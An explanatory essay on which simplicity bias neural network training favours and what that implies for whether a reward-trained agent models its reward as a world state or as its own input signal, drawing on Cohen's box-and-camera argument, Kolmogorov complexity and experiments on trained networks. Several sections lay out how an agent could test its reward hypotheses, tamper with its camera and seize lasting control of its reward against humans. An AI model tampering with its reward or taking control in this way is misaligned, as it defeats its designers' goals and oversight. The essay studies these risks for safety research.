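# Which kind of simplicity neural network training favours, and what it implies for how a trained agent models its reward

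## Two explanations of reward that fit the same data

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes actions and receives observations along with a number called the reward. Over time it learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. In many current systems the agent is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score on the training data, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score.

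Training data almost never single out one function, because many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well and differ only on inputs outside the training data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same rewards, and the agent learned to run to the right.

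A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one such rule over another that fits equally well. A simplicity bias favours rules that are simple by some stated measure, and different measures can rank the same two rules differently. The choice of measure matters in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm, because it bears on the question of what an agent trained on reward takes its reward to depend on.

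### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an agent learning its goal from what it observes cannot tell a message from what the message is about. Cohen explains their central example in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the display, software turns the image into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change its reward. The example assumes that the number on the box is exactly what the designers want the agent to raise, which removes the familiar worry that they might reward the wrong thing.

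Once the agent has some experience, two *reward hypotheses* fit that experience. A reward hypothesis is a learner's internal account of what its reward depends on. (The term doesn't refer here to the scoring networks that developers use to train chatbots, or to the thesis of the same name that all goals amount to maximising reward.) The *world-state hypothesis* is that reward equals the state that the signal represents, here the number on the box. The *signal hypothesis* is that reward equals what arrives at the agent's input, here the number the camera reads. Cohen calls them "distal" (far from the agent's computation) and "proximal" (near to it). He mentions other candidates, such as the number that travels down a wire after the software has processed the image, but two are enough to show the difficulty.

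*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the same distinction in symbols. ("Wireheading" means an agent's taking control of its own reward signal.) The world is in some state s, whose true value is an inner reward ř. The agent receives only r = d(ř), where the function d, itself a feature of the state s, represents any distortion between the true value and the agent's input. While the camera has a clear view, d returns ř unchanged and both hypotheses give the same number. If the agent rigs its sensor to report 1 always, d returns 1 whatever ř may be, and the two hypotheses give different numbers whenever ř is not 1.

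### Why more data leaves the odds alone

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for weighing hypotheses against evidence, to an idealised agent. The agent holds a large set of world models. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe; here, it takes the history so far and a proposed action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. Before any data arrive, the agent assigns each model a probability, called its prior. After each step, it multiplies each model's probability by the probability that model had given to what happened, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

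Let S be a world model built on the signal hypothesis and W one built on the world-state hypothesis. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling:

P(S | data) / P(W | data) = (P(S) / P(W)) × (P(data | S) / P(data | W))

The last factor compares how well S and W fit the data. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, each past observation and reward is equally probable under S and W, so the factor is 1 and the data don't change the odds.

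If the prior favours short descriptions, as the universal prior does by giving a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), then a ten-bit difference in length between S and W gives odds of 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the shorter one. The odds are the same after a billion rewards as after one. Ten bits is barely more than a computer uses to store one character of text. A model of cities, power grids and cameras might take billions of bits, but S and W can share all of it, so its size doesn't affect the odds.

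When the data do distinguish between the two explanations, a lead of this size soon disappears. Suppose W starts ten bits ahead but gives each new reward half the probability that S gives it. Each reward then doubles the odds in favour of S, so ten rewards eliminate the lead.

### A card in front of the camera

Separating the two hypotheses takes an event that breaks the match between box and camera. Cohen's example is a piece of paper with a different number written on it, held between them. With made-up figures:

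| | Box shows | Camera reads | Reward if the world-state hypothesis is right | Reward if the signal hypothesis is right | Reward the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Card reading 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If W had ruled out a reward of 0.9, one such observation is enough to reject W, however strongly the prior favoured it. The test can also have only one result, because the agent always receives whatever the camera reads. An agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased its designers, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

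In the thought experiment, ordinary training contains no card. Designers have good reason to keep the camera's view clear, since a blocked camera would give the agent wrong rewards. Some agents could not tamper with their rewards at all. A chess program, for example, can only move pieces, and it is hard to see how its moves could interfere with the computer that scores the game.

Deliberately adding cards to the training data may not rule out the signal hypothesis. One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea proposed showing the agent the cards a few times and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the marking is itself a signal. If the designers press a button to cancel a reward, the world-state hypothesis still fits the data, but so does a slightly longer signal hypothesis, in which reward equals the camera's number whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen allows that measures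 like this might make the signal hypothesis so long that an agent would never consider it, and he would like someone to work out whether that is feasible.

The prior matters even if the card always confirms the signal hypothesis, because it determines what the agent aims at until a card turns up and affects whether the agent looks for one. An agent that thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other, and cares only about its next five rewards, has no reason to test them. In an article for The Conversation that retells the argument, the agent takes both hypotheses seriously only if its prior contains no "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

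The full argument in the interview rests on six assumptions:

- An advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so sees the value of finding out which hypothesis is right.
- It does not begin by regarding the world-state hypothesis as far more plausible than the signal hypothesis.
- A test costs it little.
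- Its actions are varied enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward.
- It would beat weaker opponents, humans included, in a contest over that control.

If all six assumptions hold, the agent tests the two hypotheses, rejects the world-state one, and puts every resource it can get into guarding the number its camera reads. Several of the assumptions are open to dispute. Cohen himself has designed an agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires, and he accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would decide the experiment was not worth running. Simplicity bears on the assumption about how plausible each hypothesis is at the start. If an agent's inductive bias makes the world-state hypothesis sufficiently more plausible than the other, the agent never runs the test and keeps trying to raise the number on the box.

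A small simulation in *MONA* (2025) has most of the features needed to compare the two explanations. The agent moves around a grid with two blocks and receives a reward of 1 for pushing a block into a hole, less 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can collect more than one reward by first pushing a block into the camera's line of sight to obstruct its view. In the main version, though, the agent's policy comes from value iteration, which calculates the best actions from the known rules of the grid, so the result doesn't show which explanation of reward a learner would prefer.

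Højmark and colleagues tested how far a real language model sides with its grader, the process that scores its answers, when another authority disagrees. They took checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, of OpenAI's o3 during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They then trained two copies of each checkpoint further on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code while another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured how far the model sided with the grader by comparing how often the two copies wrote a given style. The difference tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

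The experiment measures whether beliefs about the grader change the model's behaviour, but it does not show that the model contains a reward hypothesis. It also does not isolate an inductive bias, because graders in real training are imperfect. Every time a wrong answer earns a high score, the data contain something like a card. The last factor in the odds formula is then no longer 1, and the growing preference for the grader could come from the evidence instead of the prior.

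### From an ideal reasoner to a trained network

The signal hypothesis is arguably simpler because it explains reward using only the agent's own input, which the agent already has. The world-state hypothesis has to specify one object in the world, the box, and tie reward to a fact about it.

Cohen claims less than this. He holds that the two hypotheses become comparably plausible once an agent's work requires it to model cameras and computers in detail anyway, because the signal hypothesis then adds little complexity. For a chess program, he thinks "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than an account that includes planet Earth and a computer running the game. His chess example shows a weakness in the intuition, because "Reward equals my input" predicts nothing until the agent adds a model of what determines its input, and that model may have to contain the camera, the box and everything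 that could come between them.

A trained policy, the rule by which the network picks its actions, may also contain no reward hypothesis at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes a network's habits without becoming its goal.

There is a wider gap between the argument and the systems people actually train. The odds formula describes an ideal reasoner with a prior over explanations. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, call such an agent "not remotely tractable", because it would have to simulate the entire world and many rival versions of it. Gradient descent instead starts from one setting of a neural network's weights and adjusts it step by step, without keeping a list of rival explanations or their priors. The result is whatever function the final weights compute.

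Cohen expects sufficiently advanced networks to do something resembling hypothesis testing somewhere in their computation, since some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes along. But such a network's prior would be a by-product of training rather than something a designer wrote down, and nothing in the argument guarantees that it halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description. The 1,024 to 1 figure applies to a trained network only if gradient descent favours short descriptions at that rate. If it favours something else, such as functions that are quick to compute or features that are easy to read off the input, the comparison between the box and the camera must use that measure instead of length.

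## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of reference machine

The ten-bit lead in the earlier example depends on each hypothesis having a definite length. The usual definition comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that produce it.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A row of a million zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a K of about a million, because it has no pattern and the program has to contain the record itself. *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) describes K(x) as the size of x after perfect compression. No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x, so researchers estimate it for real data, often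 using the size of a compressed file.

The definition of Kolmogorov complexity does not specify which machine runs the program. The usual candidates are universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can each imitate any other computer if given the right instructions. There are infinitely many of them, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. The chosen machine is called the *reference machine*, and the complexity of x relative to a reference machine U is written K_U(x).

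The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns these lengths into probabilities. If coin flips supply the bits of U's program, a particular program of L bits turns up with probability 2^(−L). The prior probability of x is the total probability of all the programs that output x, and short programs contribute most of that total. The coding theorem, which Hamzi and Dingle give as P(x) = 2^(−K(x) + O(1)), makes this precise, where O(1) stays within a fixed limit however long x is. Solomonoff induction means predicting by Bayes' rule from this prior.

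*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares a two-line Python program that prints zeros for ever with a six-line one that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. After ten zeros, a prior based on the length of Python programs therefore favours another zero. Enthusiasts see a general theory of learning in this kind of prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that the computable processes include essentially any natural environment, so a prior over all of them leaves out nothing important.

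### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The standard answer to worries about the reference machine is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a fixed program that lets U run anything written for V. One exists because U can imitate V. When U runs the interpreter followed by V's shortest program for x, it outputs x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

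Because c does not depend on x, it matters less as x grows. If c is 1,000 bits and a data set has a complexity of a million bits, changing machines alters the figure by at most 0.1%. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when a sequence follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes a Solomonoff predictor makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing machines therefore adds only a limited number of prediction mistakes, even over an endless sequence.

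Sterkenburg (2026) warns in *Solomonoff Induction* that the constant can matter. The complexities per symbol under two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows. But if one fixes the sequence first and then chooses the machines, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything".

An agent choosing between two reward hypotheses is comparing two fixed world models. Let these again be S, built on the signal hypothesis, and W, built on the world-state hypothesis. Their prior odds depend on the gap K(W) − K(S). Changing the reference machine can shift each term by up to c, and therefore the gap by up to 2c. The theorem guarantees that both machines rank S and W the same way only if the gap on one of them is larger than 2c. But an interpreter for an ordinary programming language can run to many thousands of bits, while S and W differ only in which variable the reward is read from, so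 the gap is probably too small for the guarantee to apply.

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine already has y. Taking y to be the shared model removes the billions of bits that S and W have in common. It doesn't remove the constant, because the invariance theorem for conditional complexity, which *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states alongside the ordinary one, has a constant of its own.

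Evidence also does not correct an advantage that comes purely from the choice of machine, because a clear view of the box does not change the odds between S and W.

### The box and the camera in two languages

If the agent already has a complete world model, including variables for the number on the box and the number the camera reads, each reward hypothesis adds one short piece of code that specifies where the reward comes from.

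In language A, "input channel" is a built-in instruction. The signal hypothesis, that reward is whatever is on the camera's channel, therefore takes a single instruction. The world-state hypothesis needs a longer program, because the programmer must define an object, specify which parts of the model make up the box, and pick out the number on its display.

In language B the primitive is "property of an object". The world-state hypothesis is now the shorter one, since it only looks up the box's number. To write the signal hypothesis, the programmer has to build a channel out of objects: a camera that faces the display, software connected to the camera, and an output from the software to the agent.

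The lengths below are made up for illustration.

| | Signal hypothesis | World-state hypothesis | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A ("input channel" is a primitive) | 5 bits | 25 bits | About a million to 1 for the signal hypothesis |
| Language B ("property of an object" is a primitive) | 25 bits | 5 bits | About a million to 1 for the world-state hypothesis |

The odds are 1,048,576 to 1 because the difference is 20 bits and 2^20 is 1,048,576. This is consistent with the invariance theorem. If each language can define the other's primitive in 20 bits, then c is 20, and switching languages changes the gap from 20 bits in one direction to 20 bits in the other. That is a change of 40 bits, the full 2c that the theorem allows.

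Neither language looks contrived, since A would suit someone who writes camera software and B would suit someone who keeps an inventory. A language with neither primitive might number the variables in the world model. If there were about a million variables and every number took 20 bits, the two hypotheses would be equally simple. If the language gave some variables shorter names than others, the hypothesis with the shorter name would be simpler.

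Neth makes the same point with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first seems simpler only in a language that has "green" as a primitive. Similarly, on what Neth calls a "natural" machine, a string of zeros that turns into ones is more complex than an unbroken string of zeros, but on a "gruesome" machine it is less complex.

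Goodman's puzzle is in one way easier than the case of the box and the camera. Almost everyone agrees that grue is a strange predicate, so a rule against strange machines would exclude it, if someone could state one. But "the number on the box" and "the number the camera reads" are both ordinary descriptions, so even a convincing account of which machines are natural could allow both language A and language B.

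Attempts at such an account have not succeeded. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with moves more likely where the interpreter was short. He looked for a stable distribution over machines, which would have shown which machines to weight most heavily, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require the reference machine to have a short interpreter on some agreed machine, but someone would still have to choose the agreed machine.

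Many theorists deal with this by trusting only results that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as the field's normal practice and adopts it for its own theory. By that standard, the universal prior doesn't determine whether S or W is simpler unless the gap between them is very large. Researchers can also fix one machine and state their choice openly. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this with a five-instruction machine, running every program up to a length limit. It accepts that a language model may depart from the reference just because the model has a different default prior.

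### Agents whose prior stops them from checking

A bad choice of reference machine can do lasting harm to an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that holds a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward. They construct universal priors that make AIXI behave very badly, which shows that the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI.

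Their "dogmatic prior" mixes an ordinary universal prior with an invented environment, which gets 1,000 times as much weight. The environment can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts for as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The mixture is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

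An agent with this prior that follows the policy never learns that the threat is false. The invented environment and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating from the policy has an expected value below 0.001, and the agent keeps following the policy as long as doing so has a higher expected value than that. Leike and Hutter point out that in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could keep predicting only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing.

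The constant can be small. Programs written for the original machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the machine that produces this prior. The interpreter in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the policy. Making ordinary explanations ten bits longer is enough to keep the agent from ever trying anything other than the policy.

Leike and Hutter do not discuss reward hypotheses, but the odds between S and W remain unchanged for the same reason. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what would have followed from the actions it avoids. An agent that starts out strongly favouring W is likely to avoid the test with the card.

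Extra exploration can reduce the effect of a bad prior. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp. In a broad class of environments, its average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. For the agent watching the box, exploring would include the card experiment. Exploration would stop the agent from depending on an arbitrary choice of language, and would also lead it to the signal hypothesis.

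### Two philosophical criticisms

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its predictions depend on the reference machine and that no computer can calculate them. Defenders reply that priors based on different machines converge on the same predictions as data accumulate, and that computers can calculate approximations. Neth argues that these replies are incompatible, because two computable approximations need not converge. Defenders must therefore either give up the guarantee of convergence and accept that the choice of reference machine matters, or keep the exact theory, which no person or machine can follow.

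Even full convergence would not settle the case of the box and the camera, because it applies only to the probabilities that the priors give to future observations. S and W predict the same observations while the camera's view stays clear. Two agents could therefore agree on every prediction and still disagree about what their reward depends on, with one favouring S by a million to one and the other favouring W by the same odds.

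Sterkenburg gives a stronger version of the computability problem, using an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable learner can succeed on every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns to predict it. Neural networks are computable, so each must have an inductive bias that suits some patterns and fails on others.

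That bias can always be described as a preference for simplicity in some language. Any set of probabilities corresponds to a code that describes an outcome of probability p in about −log2(p) bits, so likelier outcomes have shorter descriptions. If a network favoured the signal hypothesis over the world-state hypothesis by 8 to 1, one could say that it uses a language in which the signal hypothesis is three bits shorter, and one could explain the opposite preference in the same way. Sterkenburg adds that, for any learning method that actually runs, one can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't predict which reward hypothesis a network will favour unless the reference machine is specified.

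Sterkenburg applies this to a claim about deep networks by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They found that networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a common compression algorithm can shorten, and they saw a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that this bias represents a universal preference for simplicity. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data the bias suits. Even that is hard to answer for the box and the camera, because the compression algorithm works on strings, and there is no obvious string whose compressed size would be the length of "reward equals the number on the box".

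### Length relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and that any prior can count as a simplicity bias. They propose measuring how accessible a hypothesis is to the learner. Their example is the text of *Hamlet*, which is long when written out in full and shorter as a compressed file. Someone who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

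Formally, they give the reference machine U an *oracle* q, which stores everything the learner already has and which programs can query. They call U and q together the learner's *information vantage point*. The prior then favours programs that are short given access to q. For an untrained network, q might hold common computing operations. For a pretrained one, it might include the training data or the weights, so which programs are short would depend on the pretraining.

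Their main theorem compares this learner with any rival predictor by *log loss*, which is −log2(p) bits when a predictor gave probability p to what happened. Up to a constant, the learner's total loss exceeds the rival's by no more than the information about the data that the rival's code contains and q lacks. A program with next year's sports results written into it would beat the learner easily, but nobody can write that program without having the results. A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such information out of nothing. These theorems give a good reason to use the prior for prediction without assuming that the world is simple.

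The theorem does not rank the two reward hypotheses, however. One learner might favour S by a million to 1, and another might favour W by the same margin. While the camera's view is clear, they make the same predictions and have the same loss. When a card appears, the learner that favoured W gives the reward that arrives a probability of about one in a million. This adds about 20 bits to its loss, once, and afterwards it too favours S. Over a long run of predictions 20 bits hardly matter, and the theorem allows an excess of that size if S takes 25 bits to write from the learner's vantage point. But until the card appears, the two learners could be acting on different hypotheses about what their reward depends on. The theorem covers only log loss, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that many real settings require a learner to commit to an action.

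The oracle does not remove the need to choose a machine either. In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can build a finite oracle into a new universal machine, so that their method becomes ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine. They suggest putting several machines into q if people disagree about which to use, so that a program starts with a pointer to the one it needs. The pointers have different lengths, because the machines "cannot all share a canonical address".

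With languages A and B both in q, each hypothesis takes 5 bits in its own language plus a pointer to that language. Suppose the pointer to A takes 1 bit and the pointer to B takes 4. The signal hypothesis then takes 6 bits and the world-state hypothesis 9, which gives odds of 8 to 1 for the signal hypothesis. Swapping the pointer lengths gives odds of 8 to 1 for the world-state hypothesis. These numbers are again invented, but in this example the proposal shrinks the lead from a million to 1 to 8 to 1, so a learner could take both hypotheses seriously. Which hypothesis leads still depends on which language has the shorter pointer in q. The constants that remain in the theory could also reverse a three-bit lead.

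The proposal improves on an arbitrary choice, because what a learner already has is a matter of fact. But the signal hypothesis may not always be the accessible one, because an agent can receive an input without having a short way to refer to it. If an agent's q held a detailed catalogue of objects and no description of its own wiring, the box might be much easier to specify than the camera's channel.

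The odds between S and W also depend on how past experience enters the calculation. Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish a lifelong learner, which treats its history as data to predict, from a freshly restarted one, which has the history in its oracle and starts again with a new prior. A history in which the camera's view was always clear leaves the odds unchanged for the lifelong learner but can change them for the restarted one, because there the history affects which programs are short. A history full of descriptions of cameras would let a short program express "what the camera reads", even though no observation in that history counted as evidence for the signal hypothesis.

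Ebtekar and colleagues describe a problem closely related to the reward problem. Suppose some condition holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people start to use the system. Define "saferous" as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is then also saferous, so training on safe responses is equally training on saferous ones. In such cases, they suggest working out what their ideal learner would infer. If it avoids the mistake that a real system makes, a better general-purpose algorithm may help. If it makes the same mistake, it lacks information, and the designers have to find out what they know that the learner doesn't. In the case of the box, the designers know which of the two numbers they care about, and the learner can't get that fact from any amount of footage from a clear camera.

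## Whether trained networks find short descriptions

The universal prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. If training a network were a search for short programs, the length of each reward hypothesis in a chosen programming language would help predict which one an agent ends up with. Some experiments find that networks prefer data with short descriptions, but others find networks that predict almost perfectly without containing the short rule that generated their data.

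### Networks that produce simple sequences

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly language models (networks trained to predict the next piece of a text) prefer simple sequences of numbers. The length of the shortest program that generates a sequence can't be calculated in general, so they built a tiny language where it can be. Its expressions combine the number 2 and the position i in the sequence, using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i generates 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They found the shortest expression for each sequence by listing every expression up to a certain size.

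They then looked up the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest expression grew longer, at a rate close to that of the universal prior. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an earlier model, GPT-2, with random weights and no training. Each random network produced a string of ten binary symbols, and they measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that generates it by repetition. A row of zeros has complexity 1, and an alternating string has complexity 2. Most of the 1,024 possible strings need a block of eight or more symbols, but the untrained networks produced the repetitive strings exponentially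 more often. Training on text made the preference stronger.

Their other evidence comes from using networks to compress data. A classifier's predictions can be used to encode labels, with fewer bits for the labels it gives higher probability. The compressed file must also include the network, but trained networks compress well. For most of the data sets they tried, including standard image collections, the compressed network and the encoded labels together took less space than the labels alone. A trained network can therefore have a much shorter description than its number of weights suggests.

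*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff-style learning. Any sufficiently general predictor exploits visible regularities, so a network can compress well without weighting programs of length L by 2^(−L). The GPT-2 result is weak evidence for a similar reason, because a row of zeros is simple by almost any measure, including description length and computation time.

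Like the compression tests that Sterkenburg discusses, these experiments also give no length for either reward hypothesis.

### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to make networks approximate Solomonoff induction by choosing the training data. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Generating programs at random makes sequences with short programs common in the data, as the coin flips do in the universal prior. The networks learned to predict the programs' output one symbol at a time.

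The reasoning behind the method is that a network's log loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. A large enough network, trained perfectly on unlimited data, would therefore make predictions that approach those of a universal prior with limits on time and memory.

Larger networks did better, and every type of network tested beat a benchmark calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence, although the benchmark was loose. The networks predicted sequences from longer programs less well. On a simpler family of sequences, for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest *transformer* (the type of network behind most language models) matched that predictor.

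But the transformers did badly when the researchers extended the sequences in their simpler tests from 256 symbols, the length used in training, to 1,024. LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. A short program that generates a sequence keeps working however long the sequence runs, so the transformers had probably learned something tied to the training length. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

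The preference for short programs in this experiment came largely from the data. The experiment shows that a network can acquire such a prior, but not that gradient descent supplies one when the data come from another source. For an agent, the equivalent of this data would be its history of training tasks. If reward had followed the agent's input in most of the tasks where the two hypotheses predicted different rewards, then by the same reasoning the signal hypothesis would have a higher prior in the next task, whatever its length.

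Near-perfect training also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in every environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average log loss is η bits above the best possible. Its extra prediction error, averaged over all environments according to the prior, is at most a fixed multiple of η. In a single environment with prior weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w. Under the universal prior, w is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity, so the extra error can grow as η × 2^K. For an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, that is about a million times η.

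The proof places bad predictions after a rare event. If an opening stretch of data has probability q, the proof replaces the N predictions that follow it with coin flips. This adds at most q × N bits to the average loss, because the predictor rarely reaches that point. But in an environment that always begins with that stretch, all N predictions are bad.

The card in front of the camera could be such an event. If it came up in one training history in a million, a network could do no better than a coin flip at predicting the next 1,000 binary symbols and still have an average loss within 0.001 bits of the best possible. This is a worst case, and Li and Teng do not claim that real networks behave this way. But a network with very low training loss could still behave according to either reward hypothesis, or neither, once the card appears. Li and Teng's results support adding examples of rare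 but important cases to the training data.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test because a very short rule generates the data. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is a constant times the product of their masses, divided by the square of the distance between them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. To test whether it had also learned Newton's law, they trained it a little further to predict forces and looked at how it extrapolated. They reasoned that a network that already represented the physics should need only a few examples.

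The force predictions were poor. The researchers then gave the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems to a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a planet's mass, and distance did not appear. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

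The team also studied networks trained on the moves of the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a network often got some squares wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right, so it had kept enough of the board to do what its original training required. An agent that worked like this would have little reason to distinguish states of the world that always bring the same reward. For example, when a card reading 0.9 is in front of the camera, the reward is the same whether the box shows 0.4 or 0.7. That would favour the signal hypothesis, but only if training included cards, because different numbers on the box bring different rewards while the view is clear.

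Vafa and colleagues cite similar evidence from arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that a language model did sums using what Vafa and colleagues call "bags of heuristics" instead of one coherent procedure. For example, one rule might narrow down the size of an answer while another fixes its last digit, and together they might single out the right number. A large collection of such rules takes longer to write down than the column addition taught in schools, although it may suit a network that does many small calculations in parallel.

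Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the orbit result to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label. Before training, the labels for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly recovered the bins' positions, with an R² of about 0.86 between the real coordinates and the best estimates they could read from its labels. Newton's law requires distances, which a network cannot calculate without accurate positions.

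They then trained transformers on simpler data, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received and checked which quantities they could read off its internal activity with a linear formula.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force on the planet | R² for the shape of its orbit |
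|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks given two positions represented forces, as Newton's account does, while those given 100 represented the dimensions of an ellipse, as in Johannes Kepler's older account. The networks given 100 positions predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two.

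This weakens the orbit result as evidence against short descriptions, since an ellipse is also a compact way to describe an orbit. But it doesn't support the idea that training searches for the shortest program either, because the network's choice between the two accounts changed with how much of the past it could read, while the lengths of the accounts stayed the same. The box and the camera present the same kind of choice between two accounts that fit, so an agent's inputs and their format could matter more than a few bits of length. However, Liu and colleagues show only which quantities are present in the network's activity, and the network may not use them.

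### A short program that ordinary training missed

A network might fail to find a short program because it can't represent one, because nothing in training rewards shortness, or because gradient descent doesn't reach one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that helps separate these causes.

They start from *two-part description length*. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have a set of images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels using as few bits as possible. She first sends a model that predicts labels from images, then whatever Bob needs to correct the model's predictions. The cost is

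total bits = bits for the model + bits for the labels, given the model

A very simple model takes few bits to send but leaves many errors to correct, while a model that memorises every label needs no corrections but takes many bits to send. Under the *minimum description length principle*, the best model is the one that minimises the combined length of the model and its corrections. Ordinary training measures only the length of the corrections. The length of the model depends on the code that Alice and Bob have agreed to use for models.

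Shaw and colleagues prove that a transformer's weights can be encoded in about as few bits as the program it runs. Some weights make the network act as an interpreter for a Turing machine, and others store the program's text. The length of this encoding matches Kolmogorov complexity up to a constant, and only in the limit as the network's time and memory grow. For practical use, they also construct a related measure that gradient descent can optimise, and add it to the training objective.

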